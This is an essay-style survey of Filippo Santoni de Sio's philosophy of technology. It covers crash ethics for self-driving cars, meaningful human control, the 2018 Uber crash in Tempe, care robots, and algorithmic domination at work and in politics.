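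The white paper therefore recommends a gradual introduction that begins with partial and supervised automation, along with testing zones and new liability rules. One idea for the liability rules comes from Roman law, under which masters gave slaves a limited fund to trade with. A similar fund attached to a car, financed by insurance, could pay for damage that is nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio also asks governments to protect privacy, to make the vehicles accessible to people poorly served by current transport, and to avoid making pedestrians and cyclists worse off. He doubts that a reduction in total deaths would be enough to justify a policy that saved many drivers but killed a few more pedestrians.

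### Killing one to save others

Programmers may have to decide what a self-driving car does when it cannot avoid hitting somebody. Utilitarian philosophers would have it minimise deaths, and surveys suggest that many other people would not object. In a 2017 article, Santoni de Sio tested this answer against the Anglo-American doctrine of necessity, a defence for people who do something normally criminal to prevent a worse harm. He turned to the law because philosophers and the public disagree about such cases and judges have had to decide real ones.

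Some courts treat necessity as an excuse, meaning that the act was wrong but panic overwhelmed the person who did it. A programmer who decides calmly in an office cannot use that excuse. She would need a justification, which makes the act itself lawful.

English courts have rarely accepted necessity as a defence for killing. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a companion who seemed about to die. In 2001 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that one would die. But that twin was, through no fault of her own, preventing her sister's survival, she would soon have died anyway, and judges had authorised the operation in advance after hearing experts. To find a comparable case with a car, Santoni de Sio has to imagine six vehicles about to fall from a high bridge, where five will survive if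 the automated car pushes the sixth, whose only passenger is a toddler, over the edge.

He finds several reasons for the courts' caution. There may be no common measure for comparing lives, or nobody may be able to apply one in time. Even if lives could be compared, each person's right not to be killed is stronger than other people's claim to be rescued. The legal scholar George Christie adds that if killing a bystander were justified, the bystander's family would have no right to resist it. Courts also impose a high duty of care on drivers because cars are, in one judge's words, "potentially dangerous weapons".

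These reasons lead to fairly specific advice:

- A car may damage property to save a life, and perhaps it must.
- It may not systematically steer into people who would otherwise have been safe, even to save a larger number.
- If it has to hit either another vehicle or a pedestrian, it should hit the vehicle, even if the pedestrian crossed on a red light.
- It should not choose the vehicle with the best crash protection. That might save lives on the day, but it would penalise people for buying safe cars and so might cost lives in the long run.
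- A public authority, preferably an elected one, should make these rules, not the manufacturers.

One critic who shares the legal approach argues that Santoni de Sio's version fails in its aim of helping people who disagree about ethics, because it relies on a right to life and on the difficulty of comparing lives, and a utilitarian accepts neither as a reason. The critic proposes a narrower principle, that the car may bring about an outcome if it is better for somebody than the alternatives and worse for nobody. For example, a driverless car might come round a blind bend and meet a speeding driver. If it brakes, its passenger and the driver both die, but if it swerves off the road, only its passenger dies. Since the passenger dies either way, utilitarians and their opponents can both accept the swerve. The case of the twins fits this principle, but that of the sailors does not, because any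 of the sailors could have lived at another's expense. Nor does the principle resolve the dilemma that started the debate, in which someone who would have lived has to die so that others survive.

This objection weakens the claim to neutral ground more than it weakens the advice. Societies often let an elected body decide matters on which people cannot agree, and Santoni de Sio ultimately recommends this.

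A harder objection comes from the argument about risk that Simpson and Müller made for military robots. Nobody knows in advance who will be the bystander. If a program that minimises deaths lowered the risk for every road user, including pedestrians, each would have a reason to want it, and some would die if it were forbidden. Santoni de Sio considers a programmer who does not know her victims, but only to ask whether she is guilty of murder or manslaughter. As his worry about drivers gaining at pedestrians' expense shows, such a program may well not lower everyone's risk. If it does, his case depends on the right not to be killed having priority even when respecting it leaves everyone at greater risk before any emergency arises. Courts judging single emergencies have not had to settle whether it has that priority.

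### Whose reasons steer the car?

Controlling a car mostly means ordinary driving, since a collision is rarely imminent. In 2020 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio examined dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the automated system can drive. They wanted to make the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, precise enough for engineers to use.

The argument starts from the psychologist John Michon's 1985 division of driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational handling of the car. On this model, a driver might count as in control just because the car is going where she wants, even if she has little idea how. The software might count as a controller too, although nobody can hold software responsible.

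Mecacci and Santoni de Sio then borrow from the philosophy of action the idea that a single movement can have many explanations. A car turns right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to get home, and because she wants to be rested for work tomorrow. They order such reasons on a "proximity scale", according to how closely they bear on the car's behaviour. Close or "proximal" reasons, such as the intention to brake, are simple and usually immediate. Plans, such as driving home, are more distant, and the norms of traffic and society are more distant still. The scale also helps to identify who is in control, since the closest reasons typically belong to the driver and the more distant ones to designers, policy-makers or society at large. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a steering command to a Mars rover is closer to the rover's behaviour than the purpose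 of the trip is, even if the rover reacts 14 minutes late.

The driver's immediate intention is therefore only one of the reasons that matter. In May 2016 a Tesla driver died when his car, on Autopilot, drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a Florida highway. The car was responsive to his immediate intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not respond to that. It did not detect the truck, and when he ignored its warnings, it did not gradually slow down and stop at the roadside. So more automation can mean more human control, if it makes the car respond better to what people want.

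As an illustration, they suggest two rules for a car:

1. Act on a proximal reason unless a more distant one conflicts with it, and in that case disregard it.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Lucy distrusts her autopilot, so she drives home through thick fog herself. The car lets her drive until it has to swerve around a wreck she has not seen. It does this because it gives her plan to get home safely priority over her intention to go straight on. John reaches the same wreck in automated mode and does not feel like stopping. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disconnects both controls and pulls over, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

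Lucy's case is persuasive because the car serves her own goal, whereas John's car enforces a legal duty against him. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not necessarily campaigning for such cars, and that which reasons a vehicle should track remains a normative choice. Engineers cannot use the scale to settle that choice. If a driver crosses a solid line to avoid a child, the right response depends on ranking the protection of life above the rule about lines, and an engineer cannot derive that ranking from time or complexity. Veluwenkamp warned that applying the theory with the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. A car that always gave priority to the more distant reason would also enforce bad laws.

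### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention the crash as a warning, and its causes are unusually well documented. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

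The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object or a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid her. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when doing so could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

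An Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, initially with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

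The investigators, whose job is not to assign blame, considered her distraction the probable cause, but they also pointed to other factors. Prolonged distraction is a typical effect of relying on automation. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings of the one who remained. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. Arizona's transport department had not supervised the testing enough. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgement. The road design may also have contributed, because a decorative brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath, next to signs forbidding people to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

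The crash is a less clear example of a culpability gap than one might expect. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, so Vasquez was at fault, and the machine's unpredictability did not excuse her. Uber's managers could have foreseen that a lone operator's attention would drift. The problem is how blame was distributed, since the only person convicted had no say over the braking software or the number of operators. A prosecutor's decision that a company committed no crime also does not settle whether its managers deserve moral blame.

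There was also a gap in **moral accountability**. Vasquez could explain why she was not watching the road, but not why the car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle. Investigators later reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data, which shows that engineers can narrow this gap by making systems keep good records. **Public accountability** was weak because Arizona had no safety-focused procedure for approving tests before the crash and had still not created one when the investigators reported. Companies did not have to submit safety assessments to the federal regulator either.

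The clearest failure was in **active responsibility**, the duty to prevent harm. Uber's testing division had no staff with a background in safety management. After the fatal crash, it put a second operator back in the cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems running. It could have taken all of these steps earlier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the culpability gap partly to the number of people involved in automated driving, but the Tempe crash involved many people, and there was still plenty of blame to assign among them.

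### From theory to engineering

The proximity scale came out of a project on meaningful human control over automated driving, which Santoni de Sio co-directed from 2017 to 2020 and the Dutch Research Council partly funded. He explained in TU Delft's *The responsibility gap with self-driving cars* that the project's purpose was to find out how to minimise the risks of automated driving and make the transition to it responsibly.

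The team also applied the theory to truck platoons, convoys in which automated systems let trucks follow each other closely. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) ask what it takes to control the whole convoy. A platoon complicates the ordering of reasons, because a truck that copies the one ahead is indirectly responding to a driver its own driver may never have met. A similar problem arises in ordinary traffic, where, according to the white paper, a car that follows every rule rigidly may confuse people who interpret the rules loosely. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) returned to such encounters in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*.

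A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, also uses the scale. It adds designers and policy-makers to the diagram and traces how their reasons reach the vehicle's control software. For example, an update can make a vehicle more cautious by lowering its top speed and increasing its distance from other vehicles. Whoever decides on that update influences every later journey, even if they never drive the vehicle.

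Santoni de Sio had a more direct route into policy as a member and rapporteur of an expert group that advised the European Commission. In 2020 the group published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues). On responsibility, the group recommended identifying the obligations of everyone involved and promoting a culture in which people take them seriously. It also called for a duty to explain what the vehicles do, a fair system for attributing moral and legal culpability, and effective compensation for victims.

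Engineers still needed something they could check a design against. In 2022, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio, proposed four "actionable properties" and discussed them for automated vehicles and for AI used in hiring. The Tempe crash shows what each property would require of a car.

1. People explicitly define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. A list of mapped streets is not enough. The developers must also decide whether the car may drive where people cross between crosswalks, and keep it away from such places if it cannot handle them.
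2. The humans and the machine have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the task. The operator needs to know that the car will not brake hard in an emergency, and the car needs some way to detect that she is looking at her phone.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. An operator answers for watching the road, but the managers who decide how many operators to employ answer for that decision.
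4. There are explicit links between what the machine does and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. If the software suppresses emergency braking, an identifiable engineer or manager has approved this and knows that they may have to answer for it.

The third property closes a gap in the tracing condition. A company could try to satisfy that condition by training one operator very well and making her sign a form, but under the third property, her signature would not make her responsible for decisions that others made. None of the four properties specifies numbers, such as how many seconds of warning a driver needs.

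The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which Santoni de Sio co-edited, took the work further into engineering. One chapter, *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, by Calvert, Johnsen and George, extends the design task from the single vehicle to the traffic system around it. At Delft, Suryana tries to build responsiveness to human reasons into how a vehicle makes decisions in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

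No road trial appears to have shown that cars designed according to this framework injure fewer people than similar cars designed without it. The proximity scale and the four properties rest on arguments and illustrative cases. The closest thing to practical support is Uber's decision after the Tempe crash to restore Volvo's emergency braking, which investigators judged had reduced the risk of testing. But an engineer could have recommended this ordinary safety measure without knowing about the tracking condition.

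## Freedom at work, in care and in politics

An employer who uses software to schedule, rank and dismiss workers may understand it perfectly and accept full responsibility for what it does. That would leave no gap in responsibility, and the software would respond to the employer's reasons, much as the unlawful commander's weapon responds to hers. The workers could still complain that only the employer controls the system. Santoni de Sio's later work is largely about this kind of power that some people hold over others through machines. He had already touched on it in a 2015 paper on robots in healthcare.

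### Which parts of care can a robot do?

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) argue that judging whether a robot improves care requires first asking what the point of the activity is. A goal-directed activity, such as surgery or an ordinary car journey, is done for a result outside itself, while a practice-oriented activity, such as running round a track or reading a novel, is done largely for its own sake. Santoni de Sio and other colleagues had developed this "nature-of-activities approach" for the debate about performance-enhancing technologies, which may be welcome in surgery but spoil a sport.

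Most activities have both kinds of point, so the two authors divide them into portions. Their clearest example is collecting urine samples from children having chemotherapy. Laboratories test the samples for toxins, which can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. The nurse's visit also gives the child some human contact and lets the nurse see how the child is doing. But taking urine out of a toilet adds nothing to that contact, may embarrass the child, and endangers the nurse. The authors conclude that a robot may do this portion of the task if the nurse remains involved in the rest.

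They illustrate this with the "wee-bot", a hypothetical robot from van Wynsberghe's earlier work. It drives to the patient's room but does not enter the bathroom until a nurse confirms that she is there. It takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, never from the patient's body, and returns to the nurse, who confirms her presence again. She then decides whether to send the robot to the laboratory or have it analyse the sample itself and send the results to the oncologist. A designer could save some of the nurse's time by leaving out both confirmations, but they are meant to keep her in touch with the patient and answerable for the test.

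Lifting a patient out of bed is harder to divide. It gets the patient into a wheelchair, but it also lets the carer make eye contact, check the patient's condition and build the trust that makes patients honest about their symptoms. Some people want this contact, while others would rather use a machine and manage without a helper. Both are reasonable views of what lifting is, so the authors would leave the choice largely to the patient, at least at home. Nursing homes cannot follow every preference because they have to coordinate many people. Santoni de Sio made the same point to Sigal Samuel for her 2020 Vox article *You can buy a robot to keep your lonely grandparents company*, saying that some people find it "more dignifying to be assisted by a machine".

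Patients can choose between human and robot care only if both are available. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that care institutions are under economic pressure to replace people with machines. Institutions that have bought many robots may use them regardless of what patients prefer, so society has to keep human care available to those who want it. Santoni de Sio told Samuel that choosing robots over people is legitimate only if the choice does not result from market forces or other social pressures. He doubted that technology makes people freer just by offering them more choices, since the new choices may conceal "the closing of opportunities". He said philosophy's main task was "redefining freedom and control in the age of Big Tech".

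In the same article, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objected that if robots take over the routine tasks, carers will spend whole shifts on intense emotional work and lose the mindless moments in which they recover. Fetching a sample may therefore be valuable partly because it is dull. Santoni de Sio could reply that we should assess the whole shift instead of the single task. But the nature-of-activities approach does not determine which of the two to assess, and a hospital's managers have a financial reason to prefer whichever lets them save more on wages.

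### The book and its "design stance"

In *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, Santoni de Sio (2024) identifies three major risks. Employers can use AI to control their workforce in new ways, which could lead to domination and exploitation. People may lose control of their own decisions and responsibility for them, the subject of his earlier work. Governments and technology companies may gain more power to steer political debate, which would make it harder for people to participate freely.

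He thinks people can still protect their freedom by designing AI systems for that purpose. In one chapter of the book, he sets out what he calls the "design stance" in the ethics of technology. It belongs to the tradition of value-sensitive design, which he and van Wynsberghe had used for the wee-bot. On this view, computer systems promote some values and hinder others, so ethicists should help shape a technology from the start and not only judge the finished product. According to TU Delft, he made the same argument about robots in a public lecture in January 2021.

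The design stance makes sense only if people can choose how technology develops. Technological determinists deny this, believing that technology develops according to its own laws and changes society in ways that nobody can prevent. Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven (2021), in *The future of work*, criticise a determinist bias in the debate about AI and jobs, where participants often take the machines as given and discuss only how to deal with their effects. They want "responsible innovation", in which inclusive and deliberate public judgement governs the development of AI. According to a think-piece for UNESCO, described in the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece*, determinism also suits those who already have power over technological choices. If the outcome looks inevitable, nobody asks who chose it. This argument establishes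 only that somebody is choosing, not that the public could take over the choice.

### Why a basic income is not enough

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every member of a society. Some of its strongest advocates run AI companies. King's College London's *From innovation to inequality* gives the example of OpenAI's Sam Altman and his involvement in OpenResearch, which paid people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month in a study from 2020 to 2023.

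Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven want to do more than use such a payment to compensate people who lose out from automation. Compensation comes after other people have decided which machines to build. It also treats justice mainly as the distribution of what John Rawls called "primary goods", things such as income and rights that everybody wants whatever their plans. They draw on Michael Walzer and Amartya Sen. Walzer held that medicine, education and other "spheres" of life have their own goods and their own standards for distributing them. Sen held that justice depends on what people are actually able to do and be, and that the same income does not enable everyone to do the same things. Suppose a robot replaces a nurse and the state pays her full former wage. She still loses her part in caring for patients, and a patient who wanted a person to lift him gains nothing from her payment.

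The economics paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that an equal payment to everyone does not by itself change the variance of incomes. Other measures of inequality can change, however. If one person earns $10,000 and another $100,000, an extra $10,000 each leaves the gap at $90,000, but the richer person now has 5.5 times as much as the poorer one instead of ten times. The effect also depends on how the government funds the payment. The same paper notes that redistribution from owners of capital would probably require international coordination, because they could otherwise move their capital abroad, so even a policy of compensation depends on who has power.

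The best reply to Santoni de Sio comes from people who see a basic income as more than compensation. *Economic Sovereignty as the Democratization of Work* presents it as a source of power, because people who have one can decide what working relationships to enter, speak up and be heard at work, leave a bad job and start again. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* recommends a basic income together with public services, workplace democracy and public ownership of productive property. A courier who could pay the rent without the delivery app would be in a stronger position with the company, but would still have no vote on the app's rules. And a basic income does not help someone leave a welfare office whose software has mishandled her file, since there is no other office to go to. A basic income can reduce some people's dependence, which is more than the 2021 paper's talk of compensating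 losers suggests, but it is not sufficient.

### Domination and exploitation

Santoni de Sio uses "domination" to mean being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. The idea comes from republican political theory, which the philosopher Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s. On the more common liberal view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with them. Republican theorists object that a slave with a kind master may never suffer interference but is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time.

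A delivery app can put a courier in a similar position. It assigns the orders, sets the pay and can suspend his account. If the company can change the rules overnight and he has no way to challenge the change, it dominates him, even if he has had good orders all month. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad apply the republican theory to ride-hailing and food delivery. They argue that owners and managers dominate the workers, and that algorithms help sustain the system that lets them. This fits well with the work of Santoni de Sio, who always looks for the people responsible for what a machine does.

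Bosses had such power long before algorithms. Maas's Delft doctoral thesis, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), helps to explain what AI adds. Developers and the organisations that use their systems make decisions that affect everyone else. Because the systems are opaque, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the results, and wider social structures weaken the people who might contest them. Maas is mainly concerned with healthcare and public administration, but the courier faces the same problems. He cannot find out why his orders have stopped coming, and he has no foreman to ask.

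Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, argues instead that algorithmic management makes workers less free because they cannot foresee the consequences of their choices. A courier who refuses an order, for example, may not know whether he will get fewer orders next week. This account and the republican one lead to different remedies. If the company published all its rules and kept to them, the courier's life would be much more predictable, but the company would still dominate him if it alone could rewrite the rules. On the republican view, transparency is therefore not enough, and neither is an AI ethics that checks systems for bias and privacy but does not address their owners' power. Maas makes this criticism explicitly, arguing that the field relies too much on the liberal idea of freedom.

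Unlike couriers, internet users are not paid for the posts, clicks and attention that companies turn into advertising revenue. Santoni de Sio devotes a chapter of the 2024 book to the exploitation of these users. The 2021 paper proposed a wider notion of capital that includes people's mental capacities, because AI-driven activities draw value from them. If that is right, users are like investors who get no return and have no say in the business.

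An exchange can benefit both sides and still be unfair, as when the owner of the only well for miles charges a thirsty traveller everything he has. The companies therefore cannot answer the complaint just by pointing out that users get search engines and social media free. Nor does a lack of payment by itself show that users are exploited. The 2021 paper also discusses "citizen science", in which members of the public help researchers gather or classify data. A volunteer who shares the project's aims is not obviously being exploited, although she works for free. The user's complaint must therefore be partly about having no influence over what the company does with her contribution. Paying users for their data would not give them that influence, just as a basic income would not give the courier a vote. In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser asks whether exploitation by platforms is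 a new wrong or a new form of an old one, and the example of the well suggests that it is mostly old.

### Design for democracy

In politics, too, power can be a threat before anyone uses it. Maas cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of the big technology companies to a loaded gun lying on a table. The best-known case of someone using this power is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when it emerged that a firm had used data from millions of Facebook users, without their knowledge, to try to influence the 2016 American presidential election. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the argument to ordinary advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence what people think and do without their noticing, and over which users have little power.

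The last part of Santoni de Sio's book is about designing technology for democracy. One chapter, on deliberation and experimentation, takes up the 2021 paper's call for a public judgement on AI. Another covers aesthetic engagement and "anti-power", a term Pettit has used for protection against domination. The final chapter covers postcolonial design and "more-than-human" design, which considers other living things as well as people. Santoni de Sio's interest in aesthetics is partly personal. According to his profile at Eindhoven University of Technology, he is an amateur singer-songwriter and stage performer, and he has begun to study how the performing arts can encourage students and others to engage with ethics and politics.

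### Who commissions the design?

Powerful organisations usually pay for the systems that Santoni de Sio wants to improve. The wee-bot's two confirmations take a nurse's time, so a hospital that buys robots to save on wages has a reason to order a version without them. Uber made a comparable choice when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking in its test cars. Safeguards built into a design do not protect people for long if the customer can remove them and nobody is able to object.

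Maas also wants AI systems that protect people from domination but argues that changing the system alone cannot achieve this. Developers keep as much power as before if engineers make a system easier to explain, or if a company consults the people affected only when it wants to. Maas therefore looks for participation with "teeth" and considers other ways of owning AI. Santoni de Sio was a member of the committee that examined the thesis.

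Governments could require good design by law. But Tucker, Ericson and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that current policy, including the EU's AI Act, puts growth and innovation ahead of justice and reflects corporate lobbying. If they are right, the companies that commission the designs also help to write the rules. Regulation can still be useful, since companies would have little reason to lobby over rules that could not constrain them, but the imbalance of power that a law is meant to correct may also shape the law.

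Santoni de Sio could reply that design has always covered more than the machine. His theory of control applies to the whole socio-technical system, including its organisations and rules. A doctoral thesis he co-supervised, Ley's *It's not (just) about the robots* (2024), likewise studies care and carelessness across an automated supply chain. On this view, designing a fair scheduling system might include giving workers the right to reject it.

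This reply is open to an objection that the published critics do not raise. An employer can undo "design" if the word means only the work of engineers. Design could correct the imbalance if it also covered ownership, labour law and voting rights, but engineers and ethicists have no authority to change those. Workers would first have to win those rights from people who may not want to grant them, and a theory of design does not cover how to do that.

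Design matters more once people have some power of their own. Suppose the law required an employer to get the workers' agreement before installing scheduling software. To use that right well, the workers would need rules they can read, records they can check after a dispute, and an appeal to someone who can reverse a suspension. Engineers can build a system that provides for all of this. Without the law, an employer might still buy such a system, but he could replace it whenever he liked, so his workers would be in much the same position as the slave with the kind master.
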